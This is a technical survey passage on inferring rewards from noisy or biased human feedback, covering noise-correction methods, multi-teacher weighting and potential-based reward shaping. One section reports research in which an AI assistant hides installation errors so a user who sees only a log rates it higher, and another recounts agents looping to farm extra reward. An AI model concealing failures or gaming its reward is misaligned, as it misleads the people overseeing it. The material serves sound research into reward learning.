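Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, examined whether preferring the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour would separate what she wants from the mistakes she makes in pursuing it. They describe a person by a reward function *R*, which represents her aims, and a planner *p*, which turns those aims into behaviour and contains all her biases. An observer sees only the resulting policy, π = *p*(*R*). Any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, because a planner could ignore the reward and produce that behaviour anyway. Giving feedback is a kind of behaviour, so a teacher's feedback is also compatible with any reward function.

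Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs an object. By this measure, three absurd explanations are about as simple as any explanation that fits:

- The person wants nothing, and behaves this way anyway.
- She wants to do exactly what she does at each moment, and does it.
- She wants to avoid exactly what she does at each moment, and always picks what she wants least.

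Each needs only a description of her behaviour and a few extra lines of code. No correct explanation can be much shorter, because a program could use the explanation to reproduce her behaviour. Reversing both the aims and the planner in any explanation gives another of nearly the same length. World B does this by reversing both the goal and the teacher's honesty. These results assume a programming language in which basic operations, such as negation and picking the largest value, take little code, because a contrived language could make any explanation the shortest.

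In the corridor, a preference for short programs might still favour the honest teacher, because describing the dishonest one takes an extra "not". That advantage would be slight and wouldn't grow with more feedback. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a reasonable explanation of real people's behaviour is more complex than the absurd ones, because it has to specify how strongly each bias acts in each situation. They support this with evidence from psychology but state it only as a conjecture. They conclude that a learner needs "normative assumptions" about what people want or what counts as roughly rational, and that it cannot get these from observation. People judge each other's aims and mistakes all the time, so they must already share some of these assumptions.

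### Assuming that errors are random or rare

The most common assumption is that errors are random and average out. This works if each judgement is more likely to be right than wrong, which can't be checked from the feedback alone. The repeated answers in Yu and colleagues' experiment fit an error rate of about 14%, but they fit 86% equally well, because someone who is wrong 86% of the time repeats her answers as often as someone who is wrong 14% of the time. The lower rate is far more plausible for people watching a robot arm, but only because of what is already known about people.

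The assumption can also fail for a single step. If the teacher is wrong about that step slightly more often than she is right, collecting more labels only makes the wrong label more likely to prevail, as with the teacher who overlooked the joint limit.

Designers can instead assume that errors occur only in certain states. If they know which ones, the agent can ignore the feedback there, but it then needs another source of information about those states. Knowing only how many states are affected is much less useful. Everitt and colleagues construct a class of processes in which high rewards are common, the agent can go to any state and stay there, and at most two states have corrupt rewards. Even if an agent knows all this and uses observed rewards only as evidence about the true ones, its worst-case average loss is 0.99 per step when any of 100 states could have corrupt rewards, where 1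 is the highest possible reward. The agent explores, then settles in the state that seems best, but its observations also fit a process in which that state is the worst and another, apparently poor state is the best.

Their remedy is quantilisation, which means choosing at random among all the states whose observed reward is above a threshold. If at most *q* of *n* states are corrupt, and the conditions above hold, the best threshold keeps the average regret per step below

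$$1 - \left(1 - \sqrt{q/n}\right)^2$$

With 0.1% of states corrupt, this is about 0.06. But the designers need to know *q* to set the threshold. If they set it for 0.1% and the true figure is 1%, the same derivation guarantees only a regret below 0.34. If the true figure is above about 3%, it guarantees nothing. Everitt and colleagues also acknowledge that agents outside toy problems can rarely stay in one state and keep collecting reward. They propose a version for other tasks, but say it is unsuitable for practical use.

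### Letting several sources check each other

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns the reward of a state only while it is in that state. If the feedback there is too high, the agent has no other evidence to correct it. Everitt and colleagues propose "decoupled" feedback, in which the agent can learn about one state while it is in another. For example, a robot in the kitchen might ask a person how good it would be for the robot to stand in the shower.

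Suppose there are two states, each with a true reward of 0 or 1, and at most one of them corrupts the information the agent receives there. An ordinary agent observes 0 in the first state and 1 in the second. The true rewards could be 0 and 1, both 0, or both 1. With decoupled feedback, the agent can ask in each state about the rewards of both. If it gets the answer "0 and 1" both times, the answer must be true, because at most one report can be corrupt.

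More generally, if at most *q* states give corrupt reports, the agent can learn a state's true reward by getting reports about it from a state known to be safe or from more than 2*q* different states. In the second case, a majority of the reports must be correct.

This assumption fits a faulty sensor, whose errors depend on where the robot is when it receives the report. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that human misjudgements probably need different assumptions. For example, a teacher who doesn't know the limits of a robot arm's joints will give the same wrong answer wherever the robot asks her.

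Asking several teachers helps if they make different mistakes. If three teachers are each wrong 10% of the time, independently, their majority vote is wrong only 2.8% of the time, and more teachers reduce this further. But if they all share a misconception about 5% of the questions, the error rate can't fall below 5% however many of them vote. They would also all agree on those questions, which would look like strong evidence that they were right.

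### Learning a person's biases

If a person's mistakes follow a pattern, an agent might learn the pattern and correct for it. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) tried this with demonstrations, where the same ambiguity arises. Its 12 simulated demonstrators moved through small mazes with rewarding and harmful squares. Some planned optimally, while others were short-sighted, gave in to nearby temptations or misjudged the risk of slipping. Half of the 12 also chose with random noise. The researchers used a neural network to represent the planner and inferred the rewards from 8,000 demonstrations.

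They assumed that a demonstrator plans in the same way in similar tasks. This doesn't rule out a demonstrator who tries to get as little reward as possible, so they added one of two further assumptions. One version of the method used the true rewards from 7,000 of the mazes. In the other, they assumed that the demonstrator was close to optimal, and trained the network to imitate an optimal planner before adjusting it to the demonstrations. They then measured how much true reward an optimal planner would earn using the inferred rewards.

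| Treatment of the demonstrator | Share of maximum reward, average of all 12 | Actions predicted correctly, optimal demonstrator |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed optimal | 67.0% | 61.3% |
| Assumed noisy but unbiased | 79.7% | 59.8% |
| Planner learned from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% | 62.0% |
| Planner and rewards learned together, starting from an optimal planner | 86.4% | 63.6% |
| Planner and rewards learned together, with no such start | 2.6% | 72.4% |

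The last row shows the ambiguity. Without the assumption of near-optimality, the method predicted the optimal demonstrator's actions in new mazes better than any of the others, but the rewards it inferred were almost useless. A designer who judged the methods by how well they predicted behaviour would have chosen the one that inferred the worst rewards.

The version with known rewards learns a person's bias by checking the person against a coded reward, which it needs for some of the tasks. It would also mislead the agent if people's biases changed between tasks. Shah and colleagues call it a strong assumption that biases stay the same, since people may use different rules of thumb for different tasks. The network's flexibility also reduced performance when the demonstrator was optimal. The network trained on known rewards recovered 86.9% of the maximum reward, compared with 98.1% for an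 exact planning model.

### Choosing a model of the bias

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, studied what happens when the learner assumes a particular bias. They simulated people who were, for example, short-sighted, overoptimistic or too confident of their control over chance events. When the learner wrongly treated a biased person as merely noisy, its conclusions could be worse than if it had ignored her behaviour and kept its initial beliefs. In one small grid, a short-sighted person walks to a nearby reward because she can't see a larger one farther away. A learner that assumes she saw both concludes that the nearby reward is worth nearly as much as the larger one.

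A learner that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength often still did much better than one that used the noisy model. Even mistaking one form of short-sightedness for another did less harm than assuming there was none.

Human biases could also make behaviour more informative if the learner modelled them correctly. In a driving simulation, a driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two cars regardless of her preferred speed. A driver who planned only three steps ahead also merged if speed mattered little to her, but otherwise went off the road to overtake. A learner could infer from this mistake that she cared about speed, but only if it already knew she was short-sighted.

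Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, analysed how accurate the assumed model of the human has to be. They first show that if actions are continuous, then for any assumed model and any set of demonstrations, there could be a person whose behaviour is as close as desired to the model in every state, but whose true reward differs from the inferred one by a squared error of more than half the largest possible value. They construct this person by changing her behaviour only at the exact actions in the data, so such a case is unlikely in practice.

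Their positive result requires both the person's behaviour and the model to be strongly log-concave in the reward parameters θ. Roughly, this means that as an option's reward rises, a person who already prefers it never switches back to the alternative. With a constant *c* for the strength of this property,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert\tilde\theta - \theta^*\rVert^2\right] \le \frac{2}{c}\,\mathbb{E}_s\left[D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi^*(\cdot\mid s;\theta^*)\,\|\,\tilde\pi(\cdot\mid s;\theta^*)\big)\right]$$

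The left side is the expected squared error in the inferred reward. On the right, the Kullback–Leibler divergence *D*ₖₗ measures how far the person's actual behaviour π\* is from the model π̃, averaged over the states she visits. A small error in the model therefore leads to a small error in the reward, unless *c* is very small. With a divergence of 0.01, the bound is 0.02 for *c* = 1 but 2 for *c* = 0.01.

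Hong and colleagues also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft on a pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. As the researchers brought their model closer to the players' behaviour, the error in the pad's inferred location fell, with no sudden failures.

This is encouraging for designers who already have a roughly correct model, but it doesn't answer the no-free-lunch argument. Hong and colleagues assume that the correct model would identify a single reward. They also measure the model's error by comparing it with the person given her true reward, θ\*, which they knew in the experiments but designers normally don't know. In the corridor, a model of an honest teacher predicts the verdicts in world B perfectly, although it is as wrong as possible about how she responds to the true goal.

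### A teacher who sees only part of what happened

Preference learning with the Bradley–Terry rule avoids this problem only by assumption. The rule sets β above zero, so the better clip is always the more likely choice, which excludes world B. If people follow this rule and see everything, unlimited comparisons determine the return of every possible episode up to an added constant, which is enough to find the optimal policy. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) keeps the favourable assumption about β but drops the assumption that people see everything.

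In their example, an AI assistant installs software while the user sees only a log. The assistant can redirect error messages so that she won't see them. If the log shows no errors, she doesn't know whether the assistant left the system untouched or tried, failed and hid the errors.

Suppose an untouched system is worth 0, a failed installation with a visible error is worth −2, and one with a hidden error is worth −3, because the user will find the fault later. When she sees a clean log, she thinks there is a 90% chance that nothing happened and a 10% chance of a hidden failure, so she values it at −0.3. With β = 1, she prefers the hidden failure to the visible one about 85% of the time. An agent trained on her choices learns to value a hidden failure at −0.3, which is 2.7 too high. More comparisons make this estimate more precise but don't correct it.

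Lang and colleagues prove that when each state always produces the same observation, preference learning with unlimited data favours the policy that looks best to the person. If that policy is not truly optimal, it shows at least one of two faults. "Deceptive inflation" means the agent's behaviour looks better than it is, as with the hidden error. "Overjustification" means the agent does worse at the real task in order to make a good impression. The problem would disappear if the person knew the agent's exact policy and reasoned perfectly about its likely results, but Lang and colleagues call that unrealistic.

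If the designers know what the person believes when she sees each log, they can include those beliefs in the model. In some tasks this is enough to recover the true returns up to a constant. In others, several return functions still fit all her possible answers, and choosing the wrong one can lead to an arbitrarily large loss in true return. Lang and colleagues also show that the method tolerates some error in the assumed beliefs, though designers must still find out roughly what those beliefs are.

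Adding more teachers wouldn't correct this kind of error if they all read the same log and interpreted it the same way. A program that checked whether the installed software ran would detect the hidden failure, and its result could serve as an environment reward.

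## Correcting human reward when there is nothing to check it against

When no such program exists, the designers have to rely on an assumption about the feedback instead. They may assume that they know how often the teacher errs, that correct feedback follows a pattern that mistakes break, that only a few answers are wrong, or that several teachers err independently. Each assumption rules out some of the corruption functions in the no-free-lunch theorem and leads to a different algorithm. The algorithm can remove errors that fit its assumption, but it leaves other errors in place and sometimes makes them worse.

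### Known error rates

The corridor teacher who presses the wrong button with probability *e* gives labels that average 1 − 2*e* times the correct label. Dividing every label by 1 − 2*e* therefore restores the right average:

$$\hat r = \frac{\tilde r}{1-2e}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\hat r \mid r^*] = \frac{(1-2e)\,r^*}{1-2e} = r^*$$

With *e* = 0.4 the divisor is 0.2, so a "good" counts as +5 and a "bad" as −5. A step right therefore earns 0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 5 = 1 on average, as it should, but the correction increases the variance. A teacher who never errs always gives the same label for the same step, so the variance is 0. With *e* = 0.4, the squared label is always 25 and the squared average is 1, so the variance is 24. Even the average of 100 such labels will typically be off by about 0.5.

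In this simple case the division gains the agent nothing. The uncorrected labels average +0.2 and −0.2, they are just as noisy relative to that difference, and they favour the same policy. The correction matters when errors shift the average as well as shrinking it. Wang, Liu and Li (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, the work behind the confusion matrix described earlier, derive the version for unequal error rates. For labels of −1 and +1 it comes to

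$$\hat r = \frac{\tilde r - (e_- - e_+)}{1 - e_+ - e_-}$$

The lenient teacher had *e*₊ = 0.05 and *e*₋ = 0.35. Her "good" now counts as +1.17 and her "bad" as −2.17. The straight walk averages 4 and the pacing episode 2, the same as with a teacher who is always correct, so the agent no longer has a reason to pace for praise.

With more than two ratings, multiplying the list of ratings by the inverse of the confusion matrix gives the corrected values. For the invented teacher with three ratings, they are −1.76, −0.59 and +1.18. Her middle rating becomes negative because she gives it to so many bad steps.

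If the matrix is known and invertible, Q-learning on the corrected rewards converges to the optimal values. Wang and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the number of samples needed, which grows with one over the square of the matrix's determinant. For two ratings the determinant is 1 − *e*₊ − *e*₋, so with both error rates at 0.4 the bound is 25 times the bound without errors.

The correction requires error rates, which Wang and colleagues estimate from the labels by majority vote. For each combination of state and action, the agent takes the most frequent label as the true reward. It then counts how often the labels differ from that reward and pools the counts over all combinations. The true reward for each combination has to be fixed, because otherwise the agent could not tell a noisy label from a reward that really varies.

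The correction also requires the teacher's majority label to be right. The teacher who is wrong about cell 4 never contradicts herself, so her estimated error rate is zero and the correction changes nothing. The teacher who overlooks the joint limit approves the direct path 90% of the time and the detour 80% of the time. Under a majority vote, both paths count as good and her estimated error rate is about 15%. The direct path still scores higher after the correction because she approves it more often, whatever numbers the correction assigns to "good" and "bad".

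Wang and colleagues tested the correction by randomly corrupting the rewards in simulated control tasks and Atari games. At a noise level of 30%, correcting with estimated error rates raised the total score over five Atari games by 81%. Most of the gain came from Carnival and Alien, while the score in Seaquest fell from 409 to 262. *The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards* (2024) extends the confusion matrix to continuous rewards by dividing their range into intervals.

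A small set of cases with known answers is a safer source of error rates. Sumyk and Kosovan set aside a third of their own computer tasks, labelled with the true outcomes, to measure how often their automated judge was wrong. Across three operating systems, agents trained on the judge's corrected verdicts succeeded an average of 5.1 percentage points more often than agents trained on its raw verdicts. With a human teacher, the designers could mix clips with known answers into the session. This check is limited because an average error rate hides a misconception that affects only one kind of clip.

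### The same correction for preferences

Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, apply this idea to comparisons. They assume that chance reverses each answer with the same probability ε, below one half, whatever the two clips show. For each comparison, the algorithm calculates the ordinary preference loss twice, once for the recorded answer and once for the opposite answer, and combines the two:

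$$\hat L = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,L_{\text{recorded}} - \varepsilon\,L_{\text{opposite}}}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

In the earlier example with two clips, the loss was 0.31 for choosing the first and 1.31 for choosing the second. Suppose the first is the correct answer and ε is 0.4. The corrected loss is −1.69 when the system records the correct answer and 3.31 when a random error reverses it. The average, 0.6 × (−1.69) + 0.4 × 3.31, is 0.31, the same as the loss from an error-free label.

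The paper concentrates on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, but the correction also works for reward models. In one test, the preferences came from a program that rates how positive a film review sounds, and the researchers reversed 40% of these preferences at random. They trained a reward model on 10,000 comparisons and then trained a language model to write reviews that scored well on it. The reviews averaged 0.94 on the program's scale with the correction and 0.78 without it, compared with 0.99 when no preferences were reversed. Label smoothing, a common alternative that adds a little of the opposite answer's loss instead of subtracting it, reached 0.87.

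With the corrected loss, every answer keeps pulling the two estimated totals apart, however well the reward model already fits it. Under the ordinary loss, this pull has a strength between 0 and 1 and fades as the model comes to agree with the answer. The correction adds ε/(1 − 2ε) to that strength, or 2 when ε is 0.4, and the added amount does not fade. The pulls can cancel out only if the model sees similar pairs with conflicting answers. The theoretical guarantee avoids the problem by limiting the size of the model's parameters, and it requires comparisons that cover the relevant behaviour well.

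To reach the same guarantee as with clean labels, the designers need about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many comparisons. That is 25 times as many at ε = 0.4, but less than twice as many at ε = 0.14, the slip rate that fitted the repeated-clip experiment. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues assume that ε is known, and in practice they choose it by cross-validation, trying several values and testing each on comparisons held back from training. But the held-back answers come from the same source as the training answers, so if a teacher always prefers the wrong clip in one kind of comparison, both sets contain that mistake.

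### Filtering and relabelling

The corrections above apply one rule to every label. Other methods try to find the wrong labels. They rely on the observation that neural networks tend to learn the general pattern in their data before they memorise the exceptions, so a label that the network predicts badly early in training is more likely to be wrong.

Li, Das and Taylor (2024), in *CANDERE-COACH*, use this to clean up evaluative feedback for COACH, the method that treats "good" as "better than usual". Their procedure has five steps:

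1. Before the agent starts, the researchers train a classifier on a small set of error-free feedback. It predicts "good" or "bad" for a given state and action.
2. The agent acts, the teacher comments at fixed intervals, and the agent stores her comments.
3. At each update, the agent draws a batch of stored comments and ranks them by how badly the classifier predicts them.
4. If the known error rate is *p*, the agent keeps the best-predicted share, 1 − *p*. It reverses some of the worst-predicted labels and ignores any that remain.
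5. The kept and reversed labels train both the policy and the classifier.

The three tasks were balancing a pole on a cart, landing a simulated spacecraft, and finding a key to open a door in a small grid. The teacher was a program that used a trained expert policy, labeled every departure from the expert's choice "bad", and reversed its labels at random with a fixed probability.

With 30% of the labels wrong, agents using the filter clearly outperformed agents trained with ordinary Deep COACH, the neural-network version of COACH. With 40% wrong, they still did best, but they were unstable at balancing the pole and fell short of the 200 points that count as success in the landing task. The headline figure of 40% is therefore close to the most error the method can handle. With unlimited feedback, even unfiltered Deep COACH eventually learned to balance the pole with 40% of the labels wrong,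 so the filter's main benefit against random error is that it reduces the number of labels needed.

In one version of the pole task with 30% noise, a starting set of only 25 error-free labels was enough for the agent to raise the share of correct labels among those it used from 70% to about 95%. With 40% noise, it needed more. Li and colleagues also found that the method still worked well when 10% or 20% of the starting labels were wrong, but began to fail at 30%.

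The clean labels provide a partial check, but they cover only a few states, and the classifier has to generalise to the rest. Suppose that in the corridor they cover cells 1 to 3, so the classifier learns that stepping right is good. When the teacher who is wrong about cell 4 says "bad" to a step right, the classifier gives that label a low probability, and the agent correctly reverses it. But if cell 5 really were dangerous, the agent would reverse her warning too, because the filter treats exceptions to the pattern as mistakes. If the teacher repeats her mistake often enough before the agent discards it, the classifier may also learn the mistake.

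Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RIME*, filter comparisons without any clean labels or a known error rate. Suppose the reward model's loss on correct answers never exceeds ρ. It then gives every correct answer a probability of at least *e*^−ρ, which leaves at most 1 − *e*^−ρ for the opposite answer. If the teacher gave that opposite answer, its loss is at least

$$-\ln\left(1-e^{-\rho}\right) \approx -\ln\rho + \frac{\rho}{2}$$

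With ρ = 0.3, correct answers have a loss of at most 0.3 and wrong ones a loss of at least 1.35, so a threshold between those values separates them perfectly. If ρ is above 0.69, the ranges overlap. Perfect separation therefore needs a reward model that already scores the correct answer higher in every comparison.

In practice, RIME takes ρ from the largest loss among the answers it kept at the previous update. It adds an allowance for fluctuations, which shrinks during training because the agent's behaviour changes most at the start. RIME keeps answers below the resulting threshold, reverses those above a second, higher threshold, and ignores the rest.

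Early filtering mistakes can build up, so Cheng and colleagues first train the reward model to predict an exploration bonus, a reward for reaching unfamiliar states, before it learns from preferences. They found that this smooths the change from exploring to learning from preferences, but the bonus contains no information about what the teacher wants.

Cheng and colleagues tested RIME on six simulated robot tasks, using a scripted teacher that reversed its answers at random. They report that it did significantly better than existing methods when preferences were noisy. They also cite a finding from B-Pref, the set of simulated teachers described earlier, that an error rate of only 10% can badly damage preference learning.

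RIME checks each of a teacher's answers against a reward model trained on her other answers. Suppose she wrongly prefers the direct path over the safe detour in 90% of comparisons. The reward model learns to predict this preference, so the 10% of her answers that are correct have the highest losses. If RIME drops or reverses them, the reward model is trained only on wrong answers.

### Assuming that few answers are wrong

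A filter has to decide whether to keep each answer. Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, instead limit how much any suspicious answer can affect the reward. Their method, R3M, gives each comparison *i* its own offset δᵢ. If Δᵢ is the total reward of the clip she chose minus that of the clip she rejected, the probability of her answer becomes

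$$P_i = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\Delta_i+\delta_i)}}$$

An offset of zero gives the ordinary choice rule. A large positive offset can explain an answer that contradicts the reward. Since enough offsets could explain any set of answers, the training loss includes a penalty λ|δᵢ| for each, and the best offset then has a simple formula:

$$\delta_i = \max\left\{\ln\left(\tfrac{1}{\lambda}-1\right) - \Delta_i,\; 0\right\}$$

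When λ = 0.5, the logarithm is zero, and the offset is zero whenever the reward model agrees with the teacher. When the model disagrees, the offset makes up the whole difference, so the teacher's answer affects the reward with a strength of 0.5, however strong the disagreement. Without the offset, that strength would rise towards 1 as the disagreement grew.

Bukharin and colleagues prove a guarantee for tasks with single decisions and a finite number of states and actions. If *s* of *n* comparisons are corrupted, the squared error in the learned reward, measured on the comparisons made, is at most a constant times

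$$\frac{s + |S||A|}{n}$$

where |*S*||*A*| is the number of state-action combinations. The corrupted answers can be anywhere in the data, and a malicious labeller may even choose them. But their number has to grow more slowly than the number of comparisons. A hundred corrupted answers in 10,000 comparisons and a thousand in a million would fit this condition. A labeller who slips on 14% of her answers does not fit it, because *s*/*n* stays at 0.14 and the bound stops falling. (Hesitation between two similar clips doesn't count towards *s*, since the choice rule already covers it.)

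A misconception also usually affects a constant share of the answers, but the model can explain those answers with a smaller penalty than offsets would incur. If the teacher is wrong in every comparison that involves a step into cell 5, the model can fit all those answers by lowering the reward for that one step, with no penalty.

In tests with three simulated robots, R3M did better than standard preference learning on every task and with every kind of simulated noise. One kind came from a myopic teacher like the one in B-Pref. That teacher's errors are systematic, so R3M may help with some errors that its theory doesn't cover.

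*Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2024) uses a stricter version of the same assumption. The designers state what share ε of the comparisons may be corrupt, and the algorithm searches for the reward and the 1 − ε share of comparisons that best fit each other. This discards isolated mistakes but may keep consistent ones, since they can fit together very well.

Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, consider an agent that tries to avoid bad outcomes by maximising its average return over the worst share α of episodes, a measure called conditional value at risk. After each episode, the agent receives one comparison between that episode and a fixed reference episode. An opponent sees the correct answer to each comparison and can reverse up to *m* of these answers over *K* episodes.

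A false answer does most damage where the agent has little other evidence. The agent therefore gives less weight to comparisons that involve poorly explored features of the task, and it sets the weight before it sees the answer. With known transition probabilities, its total regret is at most of the order of

$$\frac{d}{\kappa}\sqrt{\frac{K}{\alpha}} + \frac{d\,m}{\kappa\,\alpha}$$

apart from logarithms and smaller terms. Here *d* is the number of features and κ measures how sensitive the answers are to differences in reward. The square-root term is the ordinary cost of learning, and the other term is the damage from reversed answers. For an agent concerned with the worst tenth of episodes, α = 0.1, the damage is ten times what it would be for an agent that maximises its average return over all episodes, while the ordinary cost only about triples.

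The damage per episode disappears only if *m* grows more slowly than *K*, a condition R3M also needs. The designers must provide an upper limit on *m*, and the true reward must be a weighted sum of features they already know. In simulations with four kinds of attack, the weighted method consistently had lower regret than an unweighted version.

### Several teachers

When several people judge the same behaviour, the agent can compare their judgements. If teacher *i* errs with probability *e*ᵢ, independently of the others, the best way to combine their votes is to weight each by ln((1 − *e*ᵢ)/*e*ᵢ). An expert who is wrong 5% of the time gets a weight of 2.94, and a novice who is wrong 30% of the time gets 0.85. The expert therefore overrules three novices who disagree with her, but not four. If the budget allows either one answer from the expert or three from novices, the expert is the better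 choice, because she is right 95% of the time, while a majority of three novices is right only 78% of the time.

Nobody may know the error rates at the start, but the agent can sometimes infer them from how often the teachers agree. Wang and colleagues compare their majority-vote procedure to methods of this kind for crowdsourced labels, and cite work by Dawid and Skene from 1979. With labels of −1 and +1, let *a*ᵢⱼ be the average product of teacher *i*'s and teacher *j*'s labels for the same steps. If their errors are independent and equally likely for good and bad steps, this equals (1 − 2*e*ᵢ)(1 − 2*e*ⱼ). Three teachers are enough to solve for each error rate:

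$$(1-2e_1)^2 = \frac{a_{12}\,a_{13}}{a_{23}}$$

Suppose the expert agrees with each of two novices on 68% of steps, and the novices agree with each other on 58%. The average products are 0.36, 0.36 and 0.16, so (1 − 2*e*₁)² is 0.81 and the expert's error rate is either 5% or 95%. The agent can calculate this without seeing any correct answers, but to choose 5% it has to assume that she is right more often than wrong.

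Now suppose the two novices learned the task from the same faulty manual and make exactly the same mistakes. Each is still wrong 30% of the time, but they always agree, so *a*₂₃ is 1. The same calculation now puts the expert's error rate at 32% and the novices' at zero. An agent that weights its teachers by these estimates will ignore the expert, the only reliable one.

Disagreement may also reflect different wishes, in which case weighting by expertise is the wrong approach. Kim and colleagues, whose robots serve people with different tastes, group users by preference in four steps:

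1. They train a neural network to describe behaviour by predicting how the robot's state will change. This step uses recordings from all users but none of their ratings, so the ratings' errors can't affect it.
2. For each group, a separate reward model uses these descriptions to predict "good" or "bad". The designers choose the number of groups.
3. The algorithm assigns each user to the group whose reward model best predicts her ratings.
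4. It retrains each group's reward model, mostly on that group's ratings. Other users' ratings get a small weight, which keeps the model stable when a group has few members. Steps 3 and 4 then repeat.

The tests used 30 scripted users who gave 50 or 100 ratings each. A scripted user rating a hopping robot might care more about saving energy than about posture or a regular gait. With unaltered ratings, dividing users into three or five groups and training one policy per group gave higher average satisfaction than training either one policy for everybody or a separate policy for each user. It also did better for the least satisfied 30% of users. These advantages largely remained after the researchers altered 16% or 28% of the ratings. Grouping helped because it pooled ratings from several users, and 50 ratings are too few to train a good reward model for one person.

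The method relies on members of a group wanting the same thing but making different mistakes. If a third of the users overlook the arm's joint limit, their ratings will be similar, and the algorithm can put them in their own group. It would then train a policy that pushes the joint past its limit, because it can't distinguish a shared mistake from a shared preference using the ratings alone.

### The noise in the tests and the noise in people

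| Method | Source of the correct answers | Errors added in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected rewards (Wang and colleagues) | Game or simulator reward | Rewards changed at random, with fixed probabilities |
| Corrected preference loss (Ray Chowdhury and colleagues) | Program that rates film reviews | 40% of answers reversed at random |
| CANDERE-COACH | Trained expert policy | Up to 40% of labels reversed at random |
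| RIME | Simulator reward | Answers reversed at random, with a fixed probability |
| R3M | Simulator reward | Random errors in close calls; short-sighted judgement; a further "irrational" type |
| User grouping (Kim and colleagues) | 30 scripted users | A mixture of B-Pref's error types, altering 16% or 28% of ratings |

A random reversal rate of 40% is far higher than the slip rate of about 14% suggested by Yu and colleagues' repeated-clip experiment. But the clips in that experiment were easy to judge, and people may slip more often in harder tasks or longer sessions.

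Most of the tests also leave out people's observed tendencies to favour praise, reward future actions and change their standards over time. Except for those of the short-sighted teachers, the simulated errors are mostly random. An agent that learns despite 40% random errors could therefore still fail with a teacher who is wrong about only 5% of the steps she judges, if those are the steps that reach the goal.

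## Adding human reward to an environment reward

An environment reward limits the damage such a teacher can do. In the corridor, the agent gets +10 for reaching cell 5 whatever she says, so it can learn that the last step is good even if she calls it bad. How soon it learns this depends on whether the designers apply her feedback to the reward, the value estimates, the policy or the choice of single actions.

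### How added reward changes the task

The simplest method adds the teacher's ratings to the environment reward. Take the lenient teacher who gives +1 for a step right and −0.5 for a step left, and multiply her ratings by a weight *w*, the agent's trust in her. If episodes end only at the goal and γ = 1, an agent that steps right and then back again collects

$$(-1 + w) + (-1 - 0.5w) = -2 + 0.5w$$

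With *w* = 2, each loop gives a net reward of −1, and the agent does best to walk straight to the goal. At *w* = 4 the net reward is 0. At *w* = 6 it is +1, so an agent that loops forever collects more reward than one that reaches the goal. Discounting raises the value of *w* above which looping is better. Starting from cell 4, that value is about 4.7 when γ = 0.99 and about 18 when γ = 0.9.

The limit also depends on the environment reward. If the penalty per step were 0.1 instead of 1, any weight above 0.4 would make the total reward for a loop positive at γ = 1. Designers therefore can't pick a safe weight from the teacher's ratings alone. They would also need to know the environment reward along every possible loop, which nobody knows in a large task.

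*Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020) describes the best-known case of an agent exploiting extra reward. Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal and gave it extra reward for progress, and it learned to ride in a loop to collect that reward repeatedly. Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, in *Policy Shaping*, found the same problem with simulated teachers in two small arcade games. In Frogger, where a frog has to cross a road, the agent could get stuck in a loop whenever a comment was worth more than 1 point. In Pac-Man, it moved back and forth between neighbouring cells until a ghost came close enough to drive it away.

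### The shaping theorem

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of added reward that never has this effect. The designer assigns each state a number Φ(*s*), its potential, and the agent receives the discounted change in potential on each step:

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The proof adds up the extra reward along a path from *s*₀ to *s*_T:

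$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

Every potential in between appears twice, once with a plus sign when the agent enters the state and once with a minus sign when it leaves, and the two cancel. If the final state has a potential of 0, the first term on the right disappears. In a task that never ends, it shrinks to nothing as long as γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. Only −Φ(*s*₀) remains, and it is the same for every path from *s*₀. The optimal values with the extra reward are therefore

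$$Q^*_{\text{shaped}}(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - \Phi(s)$$

All actions in a state lose the same amount, so the best action stays the best.

In the corridor, let γ = 1 and let the potential be minus the number of steps to the goal, which gives −4, −3, −2, −1 and 0 for the five cells. A step right then earns +1 and a step left −1. A teacher who gives these ratings is safe at any weight. Her "bad" for walking into the wall in cell 1 is the only rating that doesn't match a potential difference, and it does no harm. The lenient teacher's ratings can't come from any potential, because the ratings around her loop add up to 0.5, while potential differences around any loop add up to 0.

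Ng and colleagues also proved the converse, that a fixed shaping reward must take this form to be guaranteed harmless in every possible environment. A reward of another form may still be harmless in a particular task, as the lenient teacher's is in the corridor when *w* is below 4, but there is always some other task in which it would do harm.

The same algebra shows the effect of a badly chosen potential. Suppose a Q-learning agent receives the shaping reward and starts with all its estimates at 0. If we add Φ(*s*) to each estimate, the potentials cancel in the update rule, leaving the ordinary Q-learning update without shaping. The agent therefore behaves like an unshaped agent whose estimates started at Φ(*s*). A potential acts as a first guess about how good each state is, and a poor guess slows learning until experience has overwritten it.

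### Turning advice into a potential

People normally give feedback on actions, not as a potential over states. In 2003, Wiewiora and colleagues extended the theorem to potentials that also depend on the action, with *F* = γΦ(*s′*, *a′*) − Φ(*s*, *a*). The leftover term, now −Φ(*s*, *a*), differs between actions, so the agent has to add Φ(*s*, *a*) back when it chooses an action.

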